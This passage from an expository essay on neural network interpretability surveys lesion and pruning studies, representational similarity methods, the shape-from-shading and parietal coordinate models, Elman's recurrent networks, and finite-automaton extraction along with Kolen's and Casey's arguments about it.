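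Another task was to tell eastbound from westbound trains using seven features. The trained network used nearly all of them, but the procedure cut the inputs to two in all 100 runs. The remaining pair was sometimes "long car" and "triangular load" and sometimes "open car" and "white wheels". Either pair is enough to solve the task, so the smaller network can replace the original, but it doesn't describe what the original did. The same is true of compacted rule sets in XCS.

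Removing one unit at a time can also make an important function look dispensable. Suppose two hidden units do the same job and each adds 3 to an output unit with a bias of −2. With both units, the total is 4. Removing just one leaves a total of 1, so the output stays on and each unit seems unnecessary. Removing both leaves −2, and the output goes off. Mozer and Smolensky often found that they could remove a hidden unit without pushing performance below their criterion, even before retraining. But extra units don't always make a network more robust. Segee (1991) set individual weights to zero in networks trained to compute a sine curve, and found that the full networks tolerated this no better than networks pruned by Mozer and Smolensky's method.

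The damage experiments on NETtalk were less selective. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight, which had little effect even though the average weight had a size of only 0.8. Larger changes gradually worsened performance. After changes of up to 1.2 in either direction, the network relearned much faster than it had originally learned from the same score. They concluded that no single unit or link was essential. The results fit that conclusion, but small random changes to every weight partly cancel out, so the experiment is a weaker test than removing units one by one. It also couldn't show what any particular unit did.

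Bullinaria's damage experiments came closer to testing a reading. When he shrank all the weights in his network by the same factor, it began to mispronounce uncommon exceptions first, and it tended to pronounce them as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make similar mistakes. His plots of the output totals explain the order of the network's errors. All the words drift in roughly the same direction as the weights shrink, and those nearest a border cross it first. The tree, which had put "pint" in the middle of the wrong group, gave no reason to expect this order.

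### Comparing networks by their distances

Sejnowski and Rosenberg had compared their three trees by eye. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, wanted to measure similarity numerically, but knew of no accepted way to do this for two trees. They were also responding to the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who doubted that anyone could establish whether two networks represent things in the same way when their units stand for different things.

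Laakso and Cottrell's method compares two networks without using the tree. It measures the distance between every pair of examples in one network's hidden layer, does the same in the other network, and calculates the correlation between the two lists of distances. The example with a, e, c and k has six distances. If a second network had the same activations with the two hidden units swapped, neither unit would match its counterpart, but all six distances would be the same and the correlation would be 1. The method also works when the networks have different numbers of hidden units.

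They tested it on networks with three hidden units that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Five networks with the same input code but different starting weights had correlations above 0.87 with one another. Networks with three different codes for the measured light still had correlations above 0.8, though the codes were already fairly similar. A fourth code, based on each sample's serial number in a list sorted by colour, gave somewhat lower correlations. In a fuller version of the study, published in 2000, they reported that networks with different numbers of hidden units also developed similar representations.

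This supports Sejnowski and Rosenberg's view that the arrangement of patterns is more stable than the roles of single units. But all the networks had to give the same five answers. If each network represented each colour as a tight cluster, far from the others, the correlation would be high regardless of how the networks distinguished the colours. Townsend (2023) extended the method to compare the relations between representations explicitly, across networks with various settings.

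A closely related method, representational similarity analysis, is now popular in neuroscience, psychology and AI for comparing networks with brains and with each other. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that it can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. In the case of Rosenberg's vowels, a system that represented tongue position and one that represented only spelling could have similar distances between vowels, because tongue position and spelling are correlated in English. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) proposes comparing brain representations more abstractly, by which patterns are neighbours rather than by exact distances. That may make comparisons less sensitive to noise and individual differences, but it still describes only how the patterns are arranged.

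Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, also object to studying activations alone and return to contributions. They worked with ResNet-50, an image classifier. Because it has many layers, a unit's effect on the output is no longer a single multiplication, so they estimated it from gradients. They then looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. A channel is a set of units that detect the same feature in different parts of an image. Removing about 2% of the channels, chosen from the groups most closely linked to "black widow", greatly reduced the network's accuracy on pictures of that spider and left other classes largely unaffected. When they chose channels by activation instead, they had to remove more of them to eliminate a class.

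## The shape-from-shading network: what a unit responds to and what it is for

Bullinaria's tree put "give" in the wrong group because it left out the weights between the hidden units and the output. Neuroscientists had long faced a similar limit. They could use an electrode to find what makes a neuron fire, but they had to guess what the neuron is for. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at a particular angle than to spots of light. Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) recount in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* that most people then assumed these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. But boundaries are rare in images, while most cells in the visual cortex respond best to bars and edges. These cells also respond, more weakly, to texture and gradual shading.

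Those weaker responses might be useful for something other than finding edges. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to work out the shape of a surface from its shading alone. Their 1987 course notes describe the network in detail.

### A task with no edges in it

The network takes an image of a small patch of a smooth, matte surface and estimates how the patch curves. At any point, a surface has two principal curvatures, the largest and the smallest, whose directions are at right angles. On the side of a tin can, the larger curvature runs around the can and the smaller, along its length, is zero, while on a ball the two are equal.

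Sejnowski and Lehky generated 2,000 images of curved surfaces, varying the two curvatures, their direction, the position of the surface and the direction of the light. They left out sharp boundaries, so shading was the only cue. The light always came from above, because a bump lit from one side can look like a hollow lit from the other. Both curvatures always had the same sign.

The 122 input units imitate cells in the retina. They sample the image at 61 points, with an ON unit and an OFF unit at each. An ON unit responds when a small disc of the image is brighter than the ring around it, and an OFF unit responds when the disc is darker. If the brightness along a line goes 3, 4, 5, the centre equals the average of its neighbours and neither unit responds. If it goes 3, 5, 5, the centre exceeds the average by 1 and the ON unit responds. The inputs therefore do not respond to a steady ramp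 of brightness, which helps to compensate for changes in the direction of the light.

These inputs feed 27 hidden units, which feed 24 output units in a grid. The six columns stand for different orientations, and the four rows stand for the smaller and larger curvatures, each either convex or concave. Each output unit responds to a range of orientations, so the pattern across several units encodes the orientation, another case of coarse coding. Responses don't overlap this way across the rows, and Sejnowski and Lehky acknowledge that the network therefore represents curvature size poorly.

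After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. The network also did well on new images.

### Units that looked like edge detectors

A unit's receptive field is the pattern of input that drives it, which in this network one can read from the unit's incoming weights. Most of the hidden units had a strip of positive weights beside a strip of negative ones, so they would respond best to a bar or an edge at a particular angle, much like the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found. When Sejnowski and Lehky probed the output units with bars of light, those units behaved like some of the cortex's complex cells. They responded to a bar at the right angle anywhere in their field, and less if the bar was too long.

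A physiologist who recorded from these units without knowing the task would probably have wrongly called them edge detectors. This one counterexample is enough to establish Lehky and Sejnowski's conclusion that a cell's function can't be inferred from its receptive field. It is much less clear that real cortical cells compute curvature. Sejnowski and Lehky thought that experiments on people, who can estimate the slope of a surface from its shading, greatly strengthened the case that they do. But people might use other cells for this, and the resemblance between the units' receptive fields and those of cortical cells can't settle the question, since an edge detector could have the same receptive fields. Sejnowski and Lehky suggested recording from the cells while animals viewed curved surfaces.

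### The other half of a unit's connections

Sejnowski and Lehky looked at the hidden units' outgoing weights to find out what the units did. They used the term "projective field" for the pattern of units that a given unit drives. Some hidden units had outgoing weights that varied mainly across the columns of the output grid, so they supplied information about orientation. Other units had weights that varied mainly across the rows, and these distinguished convex surfaces from concave ones. A few units, with circular receptive fields, distinguished the larger curvature from the smaller.

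A toy network shows why the incoming weights can't settle the question. Suppose an image consists of three vertical strips, and hidden units A and B both have weights of −2, 4 and −2 from them and a bias of −1. Both respond best to a bright bar in the middle, which gives a total of 3 and an activation of 0.95. Now show them a shaded column whose strips have brightnesses of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. Each unit's total is −0.8 + 3.6 − 1.0 − 1 = 0.8, and its activation is 0.69. Their effects on the four output units are quite different:

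| Output unit | Weight from A | Weight from B | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bends from left to right | 4 | 0 | 2.76 | 0 |
| Bends from top to bottom | −4 | 0 | −2.76 | 0 |
| Sharply curved | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2.76 |
| Gently curved | 0 | −4 | 0 | −2.76 |

A and B respond identically to every image, but silencing A removes the evidence about direction and leaves the evidence about sharpness, while silencing B does the reverse. Replacing the pair with a single unit that had both sets of outgoing weights would not change any output. That unit would have two functions, so it would be a mistake to look for only one.

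The numbers in the last two columns are closely related to Sanger's contributions. The difference between how active a unit is and what it contributes still matters in much larger networks, as Melander and colleagues found with their image classifier.

The network's projective fields were easy to read because they ended at output units whose meaning Sejnowski and Lehky had assigned. A cell in the cortex mostly drives other cells whose function is also unknown, so its projective field is hard to interpret until those cells are understood. Even in this small network, some hidden units had irregular receptive fields, and Sejnowski and Lehky thought that combinations of units might carry information that no single unit revealed.

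Lehky and Sejnowski inferred the units' jobs from the weights. A lesion study that silenced only the orientation units would have been a more direct test. About 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance, and removing the surplus ones did not reduce it. The three kinds of unit also reappeared in many training runs from different random weights, although their details varied. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found less stability in the single units of NETtalk.

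### When the resemblance counts as support

Andersen and Zipser (1988), in *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations*, also compared hidden units with neurons, but drew a positive conclusion about the brain. To reach for an object you see, your brain has to combine the object's position on the retina with the direction of your eyes. If a light is 10° to the right of where you're looking, and your eyes are turned 20° to the left, the light is 10° to the left of straight ahead. The posterior parietal cortex plausibly does this calculation, because people with damage there often have normal visual fields but can't reach accurately for what they see.

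Andersen's recordings from monkeys, in a part of it called area 7a, had turned up an odd code. Many neurons responded to a light at a particular place on the retina, and the direction of gaze changed the strength of the response but not the preferred place. Andersen and Zipser describe the firing rate as a product:

A = G(eye position) × W(position on the retina)

They call the way G varies with gaze direction a gain field. For many cells it was roughly a tilted plane, rising steadily as the animal looked further in one direction. They never found a cell that responded to a fixed place relative to the head wherever the eyes pointed. Position relative to the head was available only from many cells together.

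The network had 100 retinal inputs in a grid, four inputs for eye position, a hidden layer, and two or four outputs for location relative to the head. Within 1,000 trials, its error was smaller than the 8° between neighbouring retinal inputs, and the error kept shrinking. The hidden units had developed the same sort of code as the neurons, with receptive fields fixed on the retina and roughly planar gain fields.

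Andersen and Zipser could also explain how units that only add up their inputs produce something like multiplication. It comes from the S-shaped logistic curve. Suppose a light always adds 2 to a hidden unit's total, while eye position sets the total from which it starts:

| Total from eye position | Activity without the light | Activity with the light | Extra response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
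| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

From the first row to the second, background activity and the response to the light both rise. From the second to the third, only the background changes. In the last step, the background rises and the response falls because the unit is nearly at its maximum. Andersen had seen all three patterns in real neurons.

This is a better explanation than a list of similar pictures, and the damage studies are independent evidence that the area does this job. Zipser later wrote that the hidden units accounted in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area, which he had not expected. A grant proposal for follow-up work, listed in the funding database Grantome, included the conjecture that backpropagation might serve as "a general technique for analyzing the mechanism of cortical computation".

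The match was imperfect. The network never produced the peaked gain fields that Andersen and Zipser found in 22% of the recorded cells, and they suggested that those cells might not take part in this calculation. The most complicated receptive fields in the monkeys looked like those of the untrained network. Different versions of the network also matched different neurons. When training could adjust the units' thresholds, background activity and visual response mostly rose and fell together, as they did in 28% of the neurons with planar gain fields. Fixed thresholds often gave a steady background, the pattern in another 48%. The network best matched the remaining 24% when Andersen and Zipser changed the code used by the output units. They took these differences as clues about the brain, suggesting for example that about half the cells receive inhibition that learning doesn't adjust. That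 may be right, but a model with several optional settings has more chances to match the data.

The effect of the output code suggests that a unit's responses contain some information about its function. The shading network shows only that this information may not be enough to identify the function.

Andersen and Zipser went further and suggested that the brain performs the transformation with "the same computational algorithm discovered by back-propagation". In *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan later trained a network on the same problem by reinforcement (learning from reward), and it behaved similarly to both the earlier networks and the neurons. The resemblance therefore doesn't depend on backpropagation and can't be evidence that the brain learns by it, even if the brain performs the transformation with the same algorithm.

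### Is a working network an explanation?

A network can perform a task the way a person or an animal does without its makers understanding how it works. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories. If nobody knows why a network succeeds, its success may be due to a detail such as the thresholds rather than to the idea the modeller wanted to test. On this view, training the shading network to a correlation of 0.9 explained nothing about vision, and any explanation had to come from the later analysis of its units.

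Berkeley makes a related point in *Connectionism Reconsidered* with pocket calculators, which get the same products as a person but use a method known as multiplication à la Russe. To multiply 13 by 12, you repeatedly halve the first number, dropping remainders (13, 6, 3, 1), and double the second (12, 24, 48, 96). You then add the doubled numbers beside odd ones: 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. A psychologist who studied the calculator to find out how people multiply would learn the wrong method, even though the answers agree.

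Mark Seidenberg, who had built a well-known model of reading aloud with James McClelland, replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) by distinguishing two uses of networks: implementing existing theories and providing general principles that apply in many domains. He held that an explanatory theory derives the facts of a particular domain from a small set of such principles. The theory behind the reading model, as distinct from its list of weights, included the claim that a single process handles regular words, exceptions and invented words, where the traditional account needed two.

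I think this is a good defence of connectionism as a source of theories, but it doesn't help much with reading a particular network.

The shading network, the parietal model and NETtalk were all trained by gradient descent, which gradually corrects errors, so no one can work out from the training method which hidden units encode orientation.

In *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998), Goldsmith answered a later version of the objection, made by Christopher Green. Green argued that the hundreds of units and connections in a network corresponded to nothing in particular, and he advised modellers to use only principles known to be true of neurons. Goldsmith replied that "theories are put forward by scientists, not by models", and that researchers often treat a network as an experimental subject. His main example is David Plaut and Tim Shallice's work on deep dyslexia, a reading disorder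 in which people make errors of both meaning and appearance. An earlier network had produced the same mixture of errors when damaged. Plaut and Shallice varied its architecture, training procedure and evaluation method, and the mixture hardly changed. All the versions had in common that each word's meaning had become an attractor, a stable pattern of activity into which similar patterns settle.

This approach meets much of McCloskey's objection because it separates the general property that matters from details peculiar to one network. Goldsmith says such work aims to find out how the basic nature of a model's internal representations contributes to behaviour that interests psychologists, not to understand those representations for their own sake. But someone who has to rely on a particular network needs the details that this approach sets aside.

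Berkeley defends a more modest use of networks, as a source of hypotheses. Researchers like elegant solutions, while evolution often produces clumsy ones, such as the panda's "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone. Backpropagation doesn't favor elegant solutions either, so it may find ones that a researcher would never have considered. If every network that learns a task depends on the same properties of the input, psychologists can test whether people depend on them too. Berkeley concedes that this assumes a workable way to find out which properties the hidden units detect, a matter he calls "controversial and problematic", citing McCloskey.

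## Recurrent networks: plots of hidden states and the extraction of automata

Each network described so far processes each input independently. A recurrent network feeds its hidden activations back in along with the next input, so its response to a word depends on the words before it. Listing the inputs that activate a hidden unit no longer describes the unit, because the same input can have different effects at different times.

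Researchers looked at the network's hidden state, the activations of all its hidden units at one moment, and at how it changes as input arrives. Jeffrey Elman, at the University of California, San Diego, plotted these changes. Others made the stronger claim that a machine with a handful of states could replace the network.

### Feeding the hidden state back

The network in Elman's *Finding Structure in Time* (1990) copies the activation of each hidden unit to a matching "context unit" after every step. At the next step, the hidden units receive both the new input and the copied values, through weights that backpropagation adjusts. Training, rather than the designer, therefore determines what the context units store.

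In a small test, a network with two hidden units had to predict each bit in a stream of 3,000 from the ones before. Every third bit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they matched, and the rest were random. After 600 passes, the network's average error dropped at every third bit, the only predictable ones. The individual outputs show that it applied the same rule at every step and was right at the unpredictable steps only by luck. It did not keep track of its place in each group of three, although the averages alone might suggest that it did. One hidden unit came on when successive bits matched and the other when they alternated.

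### Nouns and verbs from word order

Elman's main study used 29 words. A program filled in templates such as "person, eating verb, food" to make 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", and ran them together without breaks. Each word had its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked "dragon" as a noun or an animal. The network had 150 hidden units and made six passes through the text, predicting the next word after each word it read.

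No network could predict these words with certainty, so Elman compared his network's outputs with how often each word followed the same opening. He treated the two sets as vectors and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. The cosine averaged 0.916.

To find out how the network did this, he recorded the hidden state after every word and averaged the states for each of the 29 words. He then clustered the averages into a tree, as Sejnowski and Rosenberg had done with NETtalk. The tree had separate branches for verbs and nouns. The verbs divided according to whether they needed an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, the animate ones into people and animals, and the animals into large and small. Among the inanimate nouns, breakable things and food had their own groups.

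Tony Plate warned Elman that averaging could produce such groups even without learning, because the hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words. The words "glass" and "plate" tend to follow the same words, so their average states will be similar whatever the weights are. Elman passed on the warning in a footnote and recommended clustering the individual states as a check.

Another of his tests, run for a different purpose, shows how strong this effect can be. Elman replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", whose input unit had never been on before, and ran new sentences through the network without training it further. In the new tree, "zog" took the place of "man". Elman compared this to a person guessing the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context. The network had learned nothing about "zog", so the word's place in the tree can only have come from the words before it. The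 trees are therefore good evidence that the hidden state carries information about which class of word to expect, but weaker evidence that the network had sorted the words themselves into classes.

### The path of a sentence

A tree of averages also leaves out the order of events. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, turned to sentences in which order matters more, such as "boys who Mary chases feed cats". "Feed" has to agree with "boys", although "Mary" is closer. "Chases" normally needs an object after it, but here its object is "boys", at the start of the sentence.

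The vocabulary had 23 items, including "who" and a full stop. Elman gave the network 70 hidden units and 70 context units, with a ten-unit layer between the input and the hidden units and another between the hidden units and the output. When he trained it on the full mixture of sentences from the start, it failed to learn. He then trained it in four phases of 10,000 sentences each, raising the share of sentences with relative clauses from none to 25%, 50% and 75%, and it succeeded. On new sentences, the average cosine was 0.852. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a verb that agreed with "boys", not another noun.

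Nobody can plot 70 activations at once, so Elman used principal component analysis. This method finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction is a weighted combination of the original units. Suppose a network has two hidden units and reaches these states:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
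|---|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| boys | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| chases | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| chase | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.2 |

Each unit gives four different values, which are hard to interpret. But the sum of the two units separates nouns from verbs, and the difference separates singular from plural. The sum and the difference are the two principal components, and they account for 90% and 10% of the variation respectively. A component that accounts for little of the variation may still matter a great deal. In this example, the network needs the second component to make verbs agree.

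Elman ran a few sentences through the trained network and plotted the hidden state after each word along selected components. The second component marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. For "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", the two paths stayed apart throughout the relative clause and came together after the main verb, when the distinction no longer mattered. The first and third components together separated subjects from objects, and verbs that need an object from verbs that can't take one.

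Components 1 and 11 showed how the network handled one clause inside another. A relative clause followed roughly the same path as a main clause, but shifted to one side, and a clause inside that one was shifted further. After about three levels, the shifts became too unreliable to use. This hurt performance on sentences in which a verb had to agree with a noun from an outer clause. It mattered less in sentences like "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", where the network could discard information about each clause once it ended.

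The plot for number is the most convincing, because the difference lasts exactly as long as the task requires. The case for component 11 is weaker, because anyone choosing among 70 components and many pairs of them has a good chance of finding a pattern. Elman also didn't test whether changing the state along a component changed the predictions, so the plots don't show that the network used the information in this form. He noted that the method finds only linear combinations and may miss part of the computation.

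Elman compared the network to a combination lock. Turning the dial to a number moves the lock into a new state, which also depends on the numbers dialed before. In the same way, he thought of words as cues that move the network from one grammatical state to the next.

### From a network to an automaton

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, such as a combination lock. It moves between states as it reads the symbols of a string, and it accepts or rejects the string according to the state in which it ends. For example, a machine that checks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s needs only two states, "even" and "odd". It switches states when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0.

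If a recurrent network has learned such a task, its hidden states might fall into clusters that correspond to the automaton's states. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, found that an Elman network could learn to recognise perfectly the strings that a small automaton generates. Its clusters contained information about the whole path through the automaton as well as the current state.

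In the early 1990s Lee Giles and his colleagues devised a way to extract a complete automaton from a network. They describe it in Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, and a fuller account appears in Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks were second-order, which means that each weight multiplies the product of a hidden activation and an input. Since only one input symbol is on at a time, the network in effect has a separate table of weights for each symbol. The extraction has four steps:

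1. Divide each hidden unit's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N units, this divides the space of hidden states into q^N boxes.
2. Begin with the network's starting state, and treat its box as the first state of the automaton. Feed in each symbol in turn and note which box the network reaches.
3. If the box is new, make it a new state and continue from the exact point that the network reached. If it isn't, just record the transition. Try all the short strings before the longer ones, and stop when no new boxes appear.
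4. Merge any states that give the same answers for every possible continuation.

One hidden unit also serves as the output, so a state accepts a string if that unit is above 0.5.

A network with two hidden units, S and T, can track whether the number of 1s is odd. Suppose it starts with S at 0.4 and T at 0.6, and S is the output. When it reads a 0, the total input to S is 4S − 4T and the total input to T is 4T − 4S, so whichever unit is ahead stays ahead. When it reads a 1, the signs are reversed and the other unit takes the lead. Each total passes through the logistic function. With q = 3, the intervals are low (below 0.33), middle, and high (above 0.67):

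| State | Box for S, T | First point reached | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | middle, middle | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.31, 0.69: state 2 | 0.69, 0.31: state 3 |
| 2 | low, high | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.18, 0.82: state 2 | 0.82, 0.18: state 3 |
| 3 | high, low | 0.69, 0.31 | 0.82, 0.18: state 3 | 0.18, 0.82: state 2 |

The search stops after visiting three of the nine boxes. States 1 and 2 both reject, and each leads to state 2 after a 0 and to state 3 after a 1. No further input can distinguish them, so merging them leaves the two-state machine for "even" and "odd". With q = 2 the procedure finds this machine directly, and with q = 4 it finds four boxes that also reduce to two states.

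### Machines that outdo their networks

Researchers commonly tested such methods on seven small languages of 0s and 1s that Masaru Tomita proposed in 1982. Watrous and Kuhn, who had their own extraction method, list the first two as "only 1s" and "10 repeated any number of times". The fourth excludes any string with three 0s in a row, and the smallest automaton that recognizes it has four states. Giles and colleagues extracted machines from a network while it was learning this language. The number of states in the extracted machines rose, fell and then settled at four for each value of q they plotted.

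They then tried a language they didn't know, defined by a randomly generated ten-state automaton. They trained two networks with six hidden units and two with ten, on 1,000 strings each, and three of the four learned the training set. Of these three, one of the larger networks yielded a ten-state machine at q = 2, and the smaller one did at q = 2, 3 and 4. They guessed that this machine was the original automaton, then checked and found that they were right. The networks misclassified up to about 1% of the 65,535 test strings, while the extracted machine made no errors.

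Omlin and Giles repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 25 networks for each of five training sets. From each network they extracted machines with q from 2 to 10 and discarded any that got a training string wrong. They then tested the smallest remaining machine, the other remaining machines and the networks themselves on random strings of 1,000 symbols. These were the average error rates:

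| Training strings | Networks | Smallest machine | Other machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

Omlin and Giles's *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) explains that networks do badly on long strings because the hidden state can drift a little with each symbol until it ends up in the wrong region. It also proves that setting the weights by hand can prevent this.

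A small change to the parity network has this effect. When the network reads a 0, the total for S is now 2.06S − 1.94T, and the total for T is the negative of that. The weights for reading a 1 stay the same. From the same starting point, a string of 0s now takes S from 0.40 to 0.42, 0.43, 0.45, 0.46, 0.48, 0.49 and 0.51. After seven 0s, the network's output indicates that the string contains an odd number of 1s.

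With q = 2, the procedure still extracts the perfect two-state machine. The first 0 leaves the network in the same box, so the procedure records a loop and never tries a second 0. With q = 100, each of the seven 0s reaches a new box, and the extracted machine reproduces the network's mistake.

The coarse machine solves the task better, but the fine one more accurately describes what the network does on this string. A machine that gets every string right can't have 100% fidelity to a network that makes mistakes. Giles and colleagues acknowledged this, and suggested using the network to find an automaton and then using the automaton on its own.

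The extracted machine is still evidence about the network. So many ten-state machines are possible that two networks of different sizes are very unlikely to have yielded the same correct one by chance. Their hidden states must have carried most of the information that the automaton's ten states carry. But the result also depended on Omlin and Giles's own preference for the smallest machine, which they based on the idea that simple explanations tend to generalize. Giles and colleagues found that most of the other machines from their networks had more than 100 states.

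### Kolen's objection

John Kolen, at Ohio State University, doubted that the extracted automata described the networks at all. *Fool's Gold*, his paper on the subject, starts from the definition of a state in automata theory. Two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction methods instead group hidden states that are close together, but those states may later move apart.

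Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three hidden units that runs without input and outputs A or B depending on whether the first unit is negative. He started it from 1,000 points that all lay within a distance of 0.01. After seven steps, some of them gave A and others B, and after 50 they had spread across the whole region in which the network operates.

A single number that is doubled at each step, with any whole part dropped, behaves the same way. Starting from 0.300, it goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. Starting from 0.301, it reaches 0.528 after the same seven steps. If the output is A below 0.5 and B above it, the two output sequences match for six steps and differ at the seventh. Smaller boxes don't solve the problem, because halving the size of a box delays the split by only one step. An observer who sees only the boxes will conclude that the system sometimes behaves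 at random, although it is deterministic.

Kolen's other argument is that the complexity an observer finds in a system can come from the observer's choice of categories. In Kolen's example, an observer looks at a spinning wheel at regular intervals and writes r if a white dot on the wheel is on the right and l if it is on the left. If the wheel turns 50° between looks, the record consists of runs of three or four r's followed by three or four l's. Across wheels of all speeds, the runs can have any length, but the number of l's always matches the number of r's to within one. No finite automaton can check this, because it would need to count without limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the strings belong to a still more complex class of languages, even though the wheels are the same.

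This argument applies less directly to a trained network than to a wheel. The task determines which output unit counts and what its two answers mean, so an observer can't choose those freely. But the observer still chooses how to divide the hidden states, and the drifting parity network shows that this choice can change the extracted machine. Kolen also selected his network's weights to make his point, so his example proves that extraction can fail, not that it usually does.

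A companion paper, *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994), raises a more practical problem. Kolen took the grammar used by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues and ran its strings through a network with two hidden units and random weights. The hidden states formed clear clusters that matched the automaton's states, even though the network had not been trained.

This happens because small weights shrink the space of hidden states at each step. Suppose the hidden state is one number between 0 and 1. Reading a 0 halves it, and reading a 1 halves it and adds 0.5. After any string that ends in 01, the state ends between 0.5 and 0.75, whatever came before. The states therefore cluster by the most recent symbols. In the grammar that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used, the last two symbols always determine the automaton's state, so the right clusters appear without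 any training. Plate gave a similar warning about Elman's averages.

Any plot of clusters therefore needs to be compared with one from an untrained network. This objection is weaker for tasks such as parity, where the answer depends on every symbol in the string, so clusters based on the last few symbols would be useless.

Kolen did not object to extraction when the goal is to design an automaton and discard the network. He also discussed attempts to make automata easier to extract from networks. Zeng and colleagues replaced the smooth activation curve with a step function when the network runs, which limits the number of possible hidden states. Das and Mozer made the network group its own states during training. Both teams reported better generalization, but Omlin and Giles pointed out that neither had examined whether some languages are harder for such networks to learn.

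### What reliable computation requires

Mike Casey's *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996) is the best reply to Kolen, though it covers only some networks. Casey proved that if a network performs the computation of a finite automaton, the organisation of its hidden states must mirror the states of the smallest automaton that performs the same computation. Casey presented this as a theoretical basis for extraction.

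Parity illustrates the core of the argument. If a string with an even number of 1s and a string with an odd number led the network to exactly the same hidden state, the network would treat them identically from then on and be wrong about one of them. A network that is always right must therefore never reach the same hidden state for an even string and an odd one.

Noise makes this requirement stricter. Suppose noise can shift the hidden state of a two-unit network by up to 0.05 in any direction. Two states that require different answers must then be more than 0.1 apart, because otherwise noise could move both to the same point. At most about 150 points with that spacing fit in a square with sides of length 1. The network can therefore distinguish only a limited number of histories, and a finite automaton can make the same distinctions.

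Casey stated the general result that recurrent networks with noise in their hidden states can perform only finite-state computations. The original proof contained an error, which Casey later repaired in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. Maass and Orponen proved a similar result in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* for a broad class of systems, including networks of spiking neurons. In their model, even an arbitrarily small amount of noise is enough to impose this kind of limit. So whatever an observer of the wheel might write down, a noisy network could not match runs of r's and l's of unlimited length.

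These theorems rebut Kolen's argument for networks that work reliably. If a network gives the right answer for strings of any length in spite of noise, it does contain the states of an automaton, and they don't depend on the observer. The original parity network is an example. It has two stable points, and each step pulls the hidden state back towards one of them, so small disturbances die away. The drifting version has no such pair of points for long runs of 0s. The networks in the table above, with error rates of 4.59% or more on long strings, probably had similar faults.

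Even for a reliable network, the theorems guarantee only that the regions exist. The edges of the q intervals may still cut through a region or enclose parts of two regions. The theorems also do not limit the automaton to a readable size. With the same amount of noise, a network with ten hidden units instead of two could have an enormous number of distinguishable states.

### Later methods

In 2005 Henrik Jacobsson surveyed the work on extraction in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. He argued that an extracted machine allows a deeper analysis of a network than more improvised methods do, and that it fills a gap between abstract theorems about recurrent networks and scores on particular tasks.

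Later methods also moved beyond artificial languages of 0s and 1s. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici extracted machines from a network trained, like Elman's, to predict language. Their algorithm does not use the network's layout or weights. The version they used gives each state of the machine its own output, whereas earlier versions attached outputs to the transitions between states.

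In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced a different way to choose the procedure's resolution. They started from Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which learns an automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question: whether a string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. A trained network can be used to answer the first kind, by running the string through it, but not the second.

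To get around this, Weiss and her colleagues kept a rough division of the network's hidden states, itself an automaton, and compared it with the proposed one. If the two disagreed about a string, the algorithm checked both against the network's output for that string. It revised the proposed automaton if that was wrong, and if the division was too coarse, it made the division finer at that point. The researcher therefore no longer set the resolution by picking a single number in advance.

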